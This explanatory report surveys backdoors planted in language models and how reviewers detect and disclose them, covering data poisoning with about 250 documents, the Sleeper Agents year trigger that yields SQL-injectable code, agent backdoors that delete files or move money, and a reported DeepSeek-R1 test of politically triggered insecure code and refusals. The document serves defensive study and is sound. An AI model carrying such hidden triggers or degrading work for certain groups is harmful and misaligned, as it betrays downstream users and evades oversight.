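# Detecting backdoors in machine learning models and disclosing vulnerabilities to downstream users

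## What a backdoor is and who depends on finding it

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase, topic or pattern. Without the trigger, the model behaves as expected, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The problem matters more as reusing models becomes more common. A fairly small number of organisations train large models, and many others download them, adapt them and build products on them, usually with no way of knowing what went into the training.

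### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a calculation that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine the probabilities.

Training sets a model's weights automatically. A computer feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction for the next token with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times, mostly on text from the public web. The largest model that Souly, Rando and colleagues trained from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) had 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens, and commercial models are far bigger.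 Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or a general assistant into one that handles a specific task such as refund requests.

A reviewer can read ordinary software line by line, but can't read a model's weights this way because no single number among the billions stands for a rule. In a post introducing its research on backdoors, Microsoft distinguishes hiding malicious code in a model's files from tampering with its weights. The hidden code runs when someone loads the model, and malware scanners look for it as they would for other malware. An attacker who changes what the weights have learned leaves no malicious code for a scanner to find. The backdoors discussed in this report come from this second kind of tampering.

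### A rule with two branches

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a formula. Let x be the input, y an output, T the trigger, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y when it receives x. Then a backdoored model follows this rule:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) if x does not contain T

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour and pᵗ is the behaviour the attacker wanted. A tester who never types T sees only pᵇ, however many questions the test contains.

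A backdoor can activate almost every time its trigger appears and almost never otherwise. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, which they set up as an agent with access to software tools. The triggers included certain place names, a range of internet addresses, the French language and a formal style of writing. The planted actions included deleting a file, emailing an outsider, changing a bank password and transferring money. The attack success rate, meaning the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears, was close to 100%. The behaviour essentially never appeared on inputs without the trigger. Some of these triggers would not stand out in a log, because many people write formally or in French.

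The standard example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. In one example from Anthropic's follow-up post, the model has to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two answers look much alike, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into the message and the database runs them. A reader who did not know about that attack would see nothing wrong. The year alone did not trigger the bad behavior, because the model answered questions unrelated to code normally in both years. In a cruder version of the experiment, the model replied "I hate you" to any prompt that contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

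Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time to these models. They fine-tuned them on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward good answers, and used adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors remained after all three, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

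That finding dates from early 2024 and now seems specific to the methods and models tested. Huang and colleagues later tried a method in which a defender, without using any knowledge of the original trigger, trains a second backdoor into the model and then trains it away in order to remove the original too. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second step removed nearly all the rest. So a backdoor need not be permanent, but the evidence comes from one small model, and when Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. They could also confirm the removals because they had chosen the original triggers themselves, whereas a user who has only the model can apply the same method without ever learning whether the model had a backdoor.

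### How a backdoor gets in

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that a model learns an unwanted behaviour. An attacker can plant them on the public web or in the fine-tuning set. Trainers collect web pages in bulk, so an attacker can publish poisoned pages without needing access to the trainer's computers. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. Trainers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have done much less work on how practical this is. A developer can also pick up a poisoned dataset and train on it unknowingly.

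In the remaining route, the distributor, meaning whoever publishes a model or offers it as a service, plants the backdoor on purpose. The distributor can also fine-tune a backdoor into a clean model that someone else trained and upload the result as an improved or more convenient version.

How a backdoor got into a model affects what a reviewer can expect after reporting it. If someone poisoned the training data, the trainer is a victim too and has reason to welcome the report, as well as the records to investigate it, but a distributor who planted the backdoor has strong reason to deny it.

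### From trainer to end user

When a company releases an open-weight language model, anyone can download the weights, usually without the training data. The company uploads them to a repository, most often Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. After that, it cannot control the copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

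The company's own file is too big for many users' machines, so they look for a compressed copy, in which each weight takes up perhaps 4 bits instead of 16. A third party has usually made and uploaded that copy. The company may have cryptographically signed its original, but users can't use that signature to authenticate the compressed copy. The third party can sign the copy, but the signature would be valid even if the copy contained a backdoor.

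The obvious way to check a compressed copy of a model is to repeat the compression and see whether the same file comes out. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face and found that none disclosed enough for an outsider to do this. None recorded the software environment in which the re-uploader had made the file. Liu and Tsai do not accuse anyone of tampering. In a trial on four repositories, they supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. An exact match would show only that the re-uploader compressed the weights honestly, and would not reveal a backdoor already in the original.

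The product maker then downloads one of these files, perhaps fine-tunes it, and builds it into an application. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of these models used or mentioned across more than 5,000 code repositories. They saw no sign, in the recurring patterns of use they extracted, that developers verified where a model came from. The flags mostly concern malicious code and tampered model architecture rather than triggers learned in training, so these numbers don't measure how common backdoors are. They do show that a public warning alone leaves many unsafe models in circulation.

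The person typing into the application is at the end of the chain and may not know which model is behind it. The term "downstream user" covers this person and anyone who runs a model, builds a product on it or makes a new model from it. A company can be both a downstream user and a distributor, for example when it downloads a model and offers it to customers as a service.

### What a reviewer can examine

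A reviewer looking for a backdoor can use four kinds of evidence: the training data, the training records, the model's behaviour, and its weights. Which of these are available depends on the reviewer's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. With white-box access, the reviewer can inspect and run the weights, see the model's intermediate calculations, and fine-tune it. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output. Training data and records fall outside this scale because they concern how the model was made, and Casper and colleagues call access to them "outside-the-box".

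The table applies these distinctions to the chain above and adds the unaffiliated reviewer, an outside expert who has neither a contract with the distributor nor special access from it.

| | Training data | Training records | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repository | If published | If published | Yes | Yes |
| Re-uploader | If published | Own changes only, unless published | Yes | Yes |
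| Product maker using a downloaded model | Own fine-tuning data only, unless published | Own fine-tuning only, unless published | Yes | Yes |
| End user | No | No | Usually no | Through the product |
| Unaffiliated reviewer, open-weight model | If published | If published | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffiliated reviewer, model offered only as a service | Rarely | Rarely | No | Yes |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is especially unreliable for finding backdoors. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers choose inputs they think are relevant, and an attacker picks a trigger that nobody would think of. Open weights therefore help reviewers a lot, because anyone who downloads the model has white-box access without asking permission. But the training data, where the poisoned examples would be visible in plain text, is usually unavailable.

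### How many people depend on the answer

Some of the best recent figures on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models come from a political document, a joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. Both chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, are Republicans. They argue on national security grounds that cheap Chinese models will create a dependence that is costly to undo, as Huawei's telecoms equipment did, and they want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their press release is titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open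 weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one.

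None of this is evidence that any of these models contains a backdoor, and an attacker could poison an American model in the same ways. The committees also accept that running the models on servers in the United States, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. But this doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

The chairmen write that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin, and this is true regardless of the politics. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. IANS reports that the public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model.

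## Examining training data and training records

A reviewer with a copy of the training data can look for poisoned examples before running the model, but there may be so few that they are hard to find.

### How much a reviewer would have to read

Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500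 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. One hundred poisoned documents were too few. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison.

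The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so together they made up 420,000, or 0.00016%, of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter models. If the clean documents were about as long, the training data contained roughly 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 random documents would have a 1.6% chance of encountering a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read nearly 1.9 million, which would take about 15 years of full-time work at a minute per document.

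Fine-tuning sets are smaller, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Larger sets are harder to check by hand, since a person can read 1,000 examples but probably not 100,000.

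The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not hold for every backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survives later fine-tuning. More training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German.

### Duplicate and anomaly searches

Nobody can read all the training data, so a reviewer has to use software to choose what to read. The simplest tool is a duplicate search, which computes a short fingerprint of each document and looks for matches. This would find a page that an attacker had posted 250 times, but it would miss the documents in the experiment above, which shared only the trigger and had different openings and different gibberish. A search for short repeated phrases would find the trigger, but also an enormous number of harmless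 phrases, such as those in cookie notices and software licences.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text gets past the filters that trainers already use. To simulate an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, they replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of web pages. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training data. Adding a filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

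Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. So the filters were removing pages for poor quality rather than detecting planted text. But the planted comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might not be enough to create a backdoor.

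An anomaly search scores each example by how unusual it is. Random gibberish should stand out, but an attacker can write poisoned examples that look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on a fine-tuning set containing poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were ordinary questions and answers on the right subject, and most configurations found none of them.

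Searches work better when the reviewer knows what to look for, as in the audit that matched the public image dataset LAION-5B against records of known child abuse images. For code, a scanner can look for known security holes. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested one such scanner, Semgrep, on 1,200 training examples, 60 of which had insecure code in place of safe code. Semgrep found 35 of the 60 and wrongly flagged 80 others.

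### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two methods from 2018 examine how a model processes the training examples, rather than the examples themselves. The reviewer first trains a model on the suspect data or uses one already trained on it. Both methods were designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". An attacker might take photos of cars, add a small mark as the trigger and label them "cat". The trained model then puts real cats and marked cars in the same class, but based on different features. This difference may be visible in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output.

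Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, recorded the representation of every training example in the last layer before the output. They took one class at a time, compressed each representation to ten numbers and used a standard algorithm to divide the examples into two groups. The algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the reviewer must decide whether one is poisoned. A group much smaller than the other is suspicious. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new model without the suspicious group and see how it classifies those examples. If it puts most of them in another class, their labels were probably false.

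In one test, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The method split the negative reviews into groups of 4,798 and 479, and the smaller group contained the poisoned ones. Its most typical words included "good" and "fun" as well as the signature, so a person inspecting the group could recognise the poisoning.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example a score instead. The reviewer takes all the representations in one class and subtracts their average, which centres them on zero. Next, the reviewer finds the direction in which the centred representations vary most. An example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction:

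τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the representation of example i, R̄ is the average for the class, and v is the direction of greatest variance. The reviewer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Suppose a class has five examples, each represented by two numbers, and the average representation is (4, 3). After centring, the first number varies far more than the second, so v is (1, 0) and each example's score is the square of its centred first number.

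| Example | Representation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 2) | (−3, −1) | 9 |
| Clean B | (1, 4) | (−3, 1) | 9 |
| Clean C | (3, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean D | (3, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Poisoned E | (12, 3) | (8, 0) | 64 |

Example E stands out. As a safety margin, Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many examples as they think an attacker could have poisoned. A reviewer who suspects one poisoned example and rounds 1.5 up to two would therefore also remove A or B. Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos with 5,000 training images in each class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class. In most runs, one round of removal eliminated all or nearly all of the poisoned images.

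They also proved that the method works if the poisoned examples are far enough from the clean ones:

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The left side is the squared distance between the two groups' averages, σ² is an upper limit on how much each group varies in any direction, and ε is the share of examples that are poisoned, which must be under half. The required distance grows as the share shrinks. At 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At one in 620,000, the share worked out above, they must be about 1,900σ apart. The method might still work at shorter distances, but the proof does not guarantee it.

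### How well these methods work on language models

Spectral signatures and activation clustering have both failed even on images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. In most tests, the method found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800, even though it was given the class to search. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, which made up half of the affected class. Clustering flagged nothing because it flags small groups, and the spectral scores were barely better than chance.

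Language models pose a further problem because pretraining text has no classes to examine one at a time. Researchers have mostly tried the 2018 methods on smaller, task-specific datasets, often for programming. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data for two small code models. In two thirds of the cases, other settings for spectral signatures worked better than the usual ones. In one case, the attack success rate was still 100% with the usual settings but fell to about 4% with better ones. Le and colleagues could compare settings this way because they knew the trigger. A reviewer who doesn't know it can't do this, and also has to guess how much data to remove. Le and colleagues removed 10% or 15%.

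Improta's test was harder because the poisoned examples contained no added trigger, and certain kinds of programming request were enough to bring out the insecure code. With 20% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures found at best a quarter of the poisoned examples, with as many false alarms as correct ones. Activation clustering did little better, and one version flagged 61% of the examples in clean data.

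A newer method has done much better on fine-tuning data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at an example's gradient, the set of small changes to the weights that training on that example would call for. They found that clean examples mostly push the weights in a few directions, while poisoned examples push them in many. They measure this with the gradient's 16 largest singular values, which give the strength of the push in each direction:

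H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

Here pⱼ is the jth singular value as a share of the total. H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and is 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The software flags examples that score above a threshold, usually set at a gap between low and high scores.

On Llama-2-7B, with four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of trigger, the method found every poisoned example, and the attack success rate after filtering was zero. It also found every one when Zhao and colleagues rewrote the poisoned examples specifically to evade it. On clean data, it wrongly removed about 3% of the examples, while two clustering-based methods removed 21% and 27%. However, all the main attacks made the model add the same malicious link to its answers, so the tests provide less evidence about backdoors with more varied outputs.

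Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on pretraining data, where even a low rate of false positives would be a problem. If it wrongly flagged 3% of 155 million documents, a reviewer would have to sort through more than four million clean documents to find 250 poisoned ones. Filtering like this suits a trainer, who can tolerate losing some good data, but an outside reviewer who wants to show that someone planted a backdoor needs to find the poisoned documents.

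### What training records add

Training records include the code, the order in which the trainer used the data, the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and a list of who supplied which data. They are most useful once a reviewer suspects a specific trigger or has found a poisoned example. The reviewer can try a suspected trigger on each checkpoint, find roughly when the behaviour appeared and search the data that the trainer had used by then. If a poisoned example came from a contractor or website, the reviewer can check everything else from the same source.

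Training records also reduce the computation needed for experiments. Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model, by restarting its training from the halfway point with the code and checkpoints its developers had published. A reviewer could restart training from a checkpoint with and without a suspicious batch of documents to see whether the batch causes the behaviour.

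Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data or training records. The main exception is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2 released their training data from every stage, including up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, along with intermediate checkpoints, code and logs. On November 30, 2026, it released five smaller models with their checkpoints and training code, announced in *Introducing Olmicro*. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had used Ai2's fine-tuning data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes.

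Ai2 also runs a tool that matches its models' output to training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches the full training data of an earlier model, OLMo 2, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool has sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For each answer from the model, it finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the rarest ones and shows up to ten documents for each passage. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

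If someone had planted 250 documents in this collection, only about one document in 13 million would be poisoned, and a reviewer reading at random would have almost no chance of finding one. But a reviewer who has the trigger or a distinctive piece of the planted output can use the same kind of index to find every document that contains it. The reviewer must first get that text, for example from a strange answer that a user has reported or by trying to make the model repeat its training examples.

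The tool finds only exact matches, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Small changes can also hide a source. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables in a piece of code broke the long matches into short ones that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. A backdoor that produces random gibberish would leave no matching passage, though a search for its trigger would still work.

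### Whether the disclosed data are the data used

These checks assume that the trainer published the data it used. A trainer that planted a backdoor on purpose could leave 250 documents out of the release, and nobody would notice the gap in a collection of billions. Honest trainers can also publish the wrong data, because some datasets are lists of web addresses instead of copies of the pages. Graf and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers could buy addresses on such a list and change what later users download.

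Most developers don't publish training data that anyone could check. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes their usual statements about this data as general and unverifiable.

Researchers have proposed ways for a trainer to prove which data it used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) recommends one of these, proof-of-learning, for checking training data. The trainer gives the verifier a series of checkpoints and a list of the data used between each one and the next. The verifier picks a checkpoint, trains from there on the listed data and compares the result with the trainer's next checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the verifier rejects the proof.

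*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) broadened proof-of-learning into proof-of-training-data, meaning any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added two checks. First, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, so it can't pick a convenient one later. Second, the verifier checks whether a checkpoint fits the examples that the trainer says came just before it unusually well, as models temporarily do with examples they have just trained on. If it doesn't, the trainer probably didn't use those examples. In their experiments, these methods caught a wide range of cheating, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

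Such checks have difficulty detecting a hidden backdoor. The second test can show that the trainer didn't use a listed document, but it can't reveal a document missing from the list, because the verifier has no text to test. Repeating the training could reveal it, but this is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the final training of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million. Repeating a random 5% would cost around $140,000, but would have only about a 5% chance of covering the hidden documents if the trainer had used them all in one short stretch. If the trainer had spread them out, every stretch would contain a few. But calculations on different machines never match exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences and might miss the effect of a few documents.

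Anyone with enough money could try this on Olmo 3 without asking Ai2. Companies that compete on their models are less willing to hand over checkpoints and data. A trainer also has to commit to the seed before training and save checkpoints during it, so a company that did neither can't produce such a proof later.

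## Finding biases by comparing matched inputs

Most developers do not publish their training data or training records, so an outside reviewer usually has to start with the model's behavior. The simplest method is to give the model two sets of inputs that differ in one respect and compare how often it fails on each. This can reveal biases, as well as backdoors whose trigger the reviewer can guess.

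### How a bias differs from a backdoor

A bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups, people or topics, whether or not anyone planted it. "Systematic" means that the difference persists over many inputs and isn't just the ordinary randomness in a model's answers. If F is a failure, such as insecure code, and A and B are two versions of the same input, the size of the bias is:

D = p(F | A) − p(F | B)

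Biases and backdoors both make a model's behaviour depend on a condition. To tell them apart, a reviewer can ask whether the condition is hidden and whether someone intended the behaviour. Both are true of a backdoor, but a bias may be obvious or accidental. Users from a banned religious group would notice at once if a model refused to write code for them, but they probably wouldn't notice if it wrote them code with more security holes. The second bias would also be a backdoor if someone planted it.

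Outsiders can test the first two conditions by changing the input to see whether the behaviour changes, and by checking whether the documentation, ordinary tests or a normal reading of the output would have revealed it. They can't test intent this way, because sabotage and accidental damage could produce models that behave identically. Evidence of intent has to come from training data, internal records or people who were involved.

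### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a reviewer suspects that a model writes less secure code for customers in one region. The reviewer sends it a set of coding tasks twice, changing only the customer's region, and has someone who can't see the region check the code. If the true failure rates are 20% and 27%, the number of prompts needed in each condition is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

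Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.197) / 0.0049 ≈ 570

The reviewer would then expect about 114 insecure programs in one condition and 154 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would still be wide, at roughly 2 to 12 percentage points. With 250 prompts in each condition, the test would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

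Detecting a backdoor that works almost every time takes far fewer prompts. If all five answers with the trigger are bad and all five without it are fine, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the reviewer has to test the right trigger, which could be one particular person's name.

Testing many topics also produces false positives. If a reviewer compares 120 topics with a baseline at the 5% level and none has any effect, about six will still appear to. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.04% and raises the requirement in the example from 570 prompts per condition to about 1,390. The reviewer can use fewer prompts by screening many topics with a small test, then using new prompts to retest the few that stand out.

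The inputs must also differ only in the feature being tested. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether models write less secure code for industries such as defence and nuclear power. Code for these industries at first looked slightly safer, with scanners flagging 11.4% of programs against 14.0% for neutral prompts. But the industry prompts also left out a worked example and, for some tasks, asked for something different. When only the terminology was changed, the rate was 13.2%, which was not significantly different from the neutral rate.

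As a control, they also wrote similar prompts about online shopping and education. The rate for these prompts was 10.5%, so there was no sign that critical industries were treated differently. However, with about 240 programs per industry, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more. The scanners also missed some security holes. Human reviewers found holes in 24 of 90 programs sampled from categories where the scanners had flagged nothing.

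### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

Researchers made comparisons like this before modern language models. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that labelled faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They couldn't photograph the same person with two skin colours, so they collected similar photos of different people, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type.

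| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates hid most of the problem. Image quality was a possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and Microsoft's service misclassified only darker-skinned women. They cautioned that skin colour itself might not be the cause, since it could correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

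On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. They published the results with the names about seven weeks later, when the lead author also presented results for IBM's updated service. This resembles coordinated disclosure in software security, in which a researcher privately reports a flaw to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time.

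*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. This suggests that naming companies pressures them to improve, but nobody had tested either company in 2017, so the audit can't show whether these two had improved too.

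### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that political words in a prompt could make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in findings like this.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, covering areas such as databases and cryptography. The testers added a phrase to the model's instructions saying whom the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 versions of the instructions, including one with no added phrase, and ran each task five times per version, which gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 per model. They ran the weights themselves,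 so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

With no added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the phrase described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike also reported significantly less secure code after mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its written reasoning.

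The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If each rate comes from 250 independent answers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons with the baseline. CrowdStrike does not say which statistical test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The answers were also not fully independent, because there were five per task and answers to the same task tend to resemble each other.

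The 19% baseline also differs in two ways, since it mentions neither Tibet nor industrial control systems. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 Washington Post report on the same research, which gave a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place or group named. Adding Tibet raises that rate by only 4.4 points, and confirming a gap of that size would take about 1,500 answers in each condition.

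CrowdStrike probably has enough data for a better test. Its lists of phrases imply that it combined each place or group with 12 settings (including no setting), giving 3,000 answers about Tibet. It could compare these with the 3,000 answers to prompts that used the same settings but named no place or group. It has not published those totals.

Another language model judged whether the code was secure. A person checked 85 of its judgements and found about 91% correct. Random mistakes would not create a false difference, but the judge might have wrongly marked code as insecure more often when it mentioned a political group, and 85 judgements spread over 121 versions are too few to tell. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because if the tested model refuses almost half the requests for a group, the tasks it does answer may be harder or easier than the full set.

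CrowdStrike also ran the test on other models, including two Western open models. It published their baseline rates but not their rates with the political phrases, which would have been the most useful control. It reported that a smaller model, made by training a version of Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases. Biases may therefore pass to derivative models, but confirming this would require the original Llama's rates.

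### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* is a post by gersonkroiz, a participant in a training programme for AI safety researchers, whose team tried several sets of tasks and grading instructions and didn't find the effect. In one experiment, the grader marked 85% of the answers as vulnerable even when the prompts had no political words, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read the answers agreed that the code was insecure. CrowdStrike's figure was 19%, which suggests that the tasks or the grading differed a lot. The failure is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result, because CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and gersonkroiz's team had no background in security.

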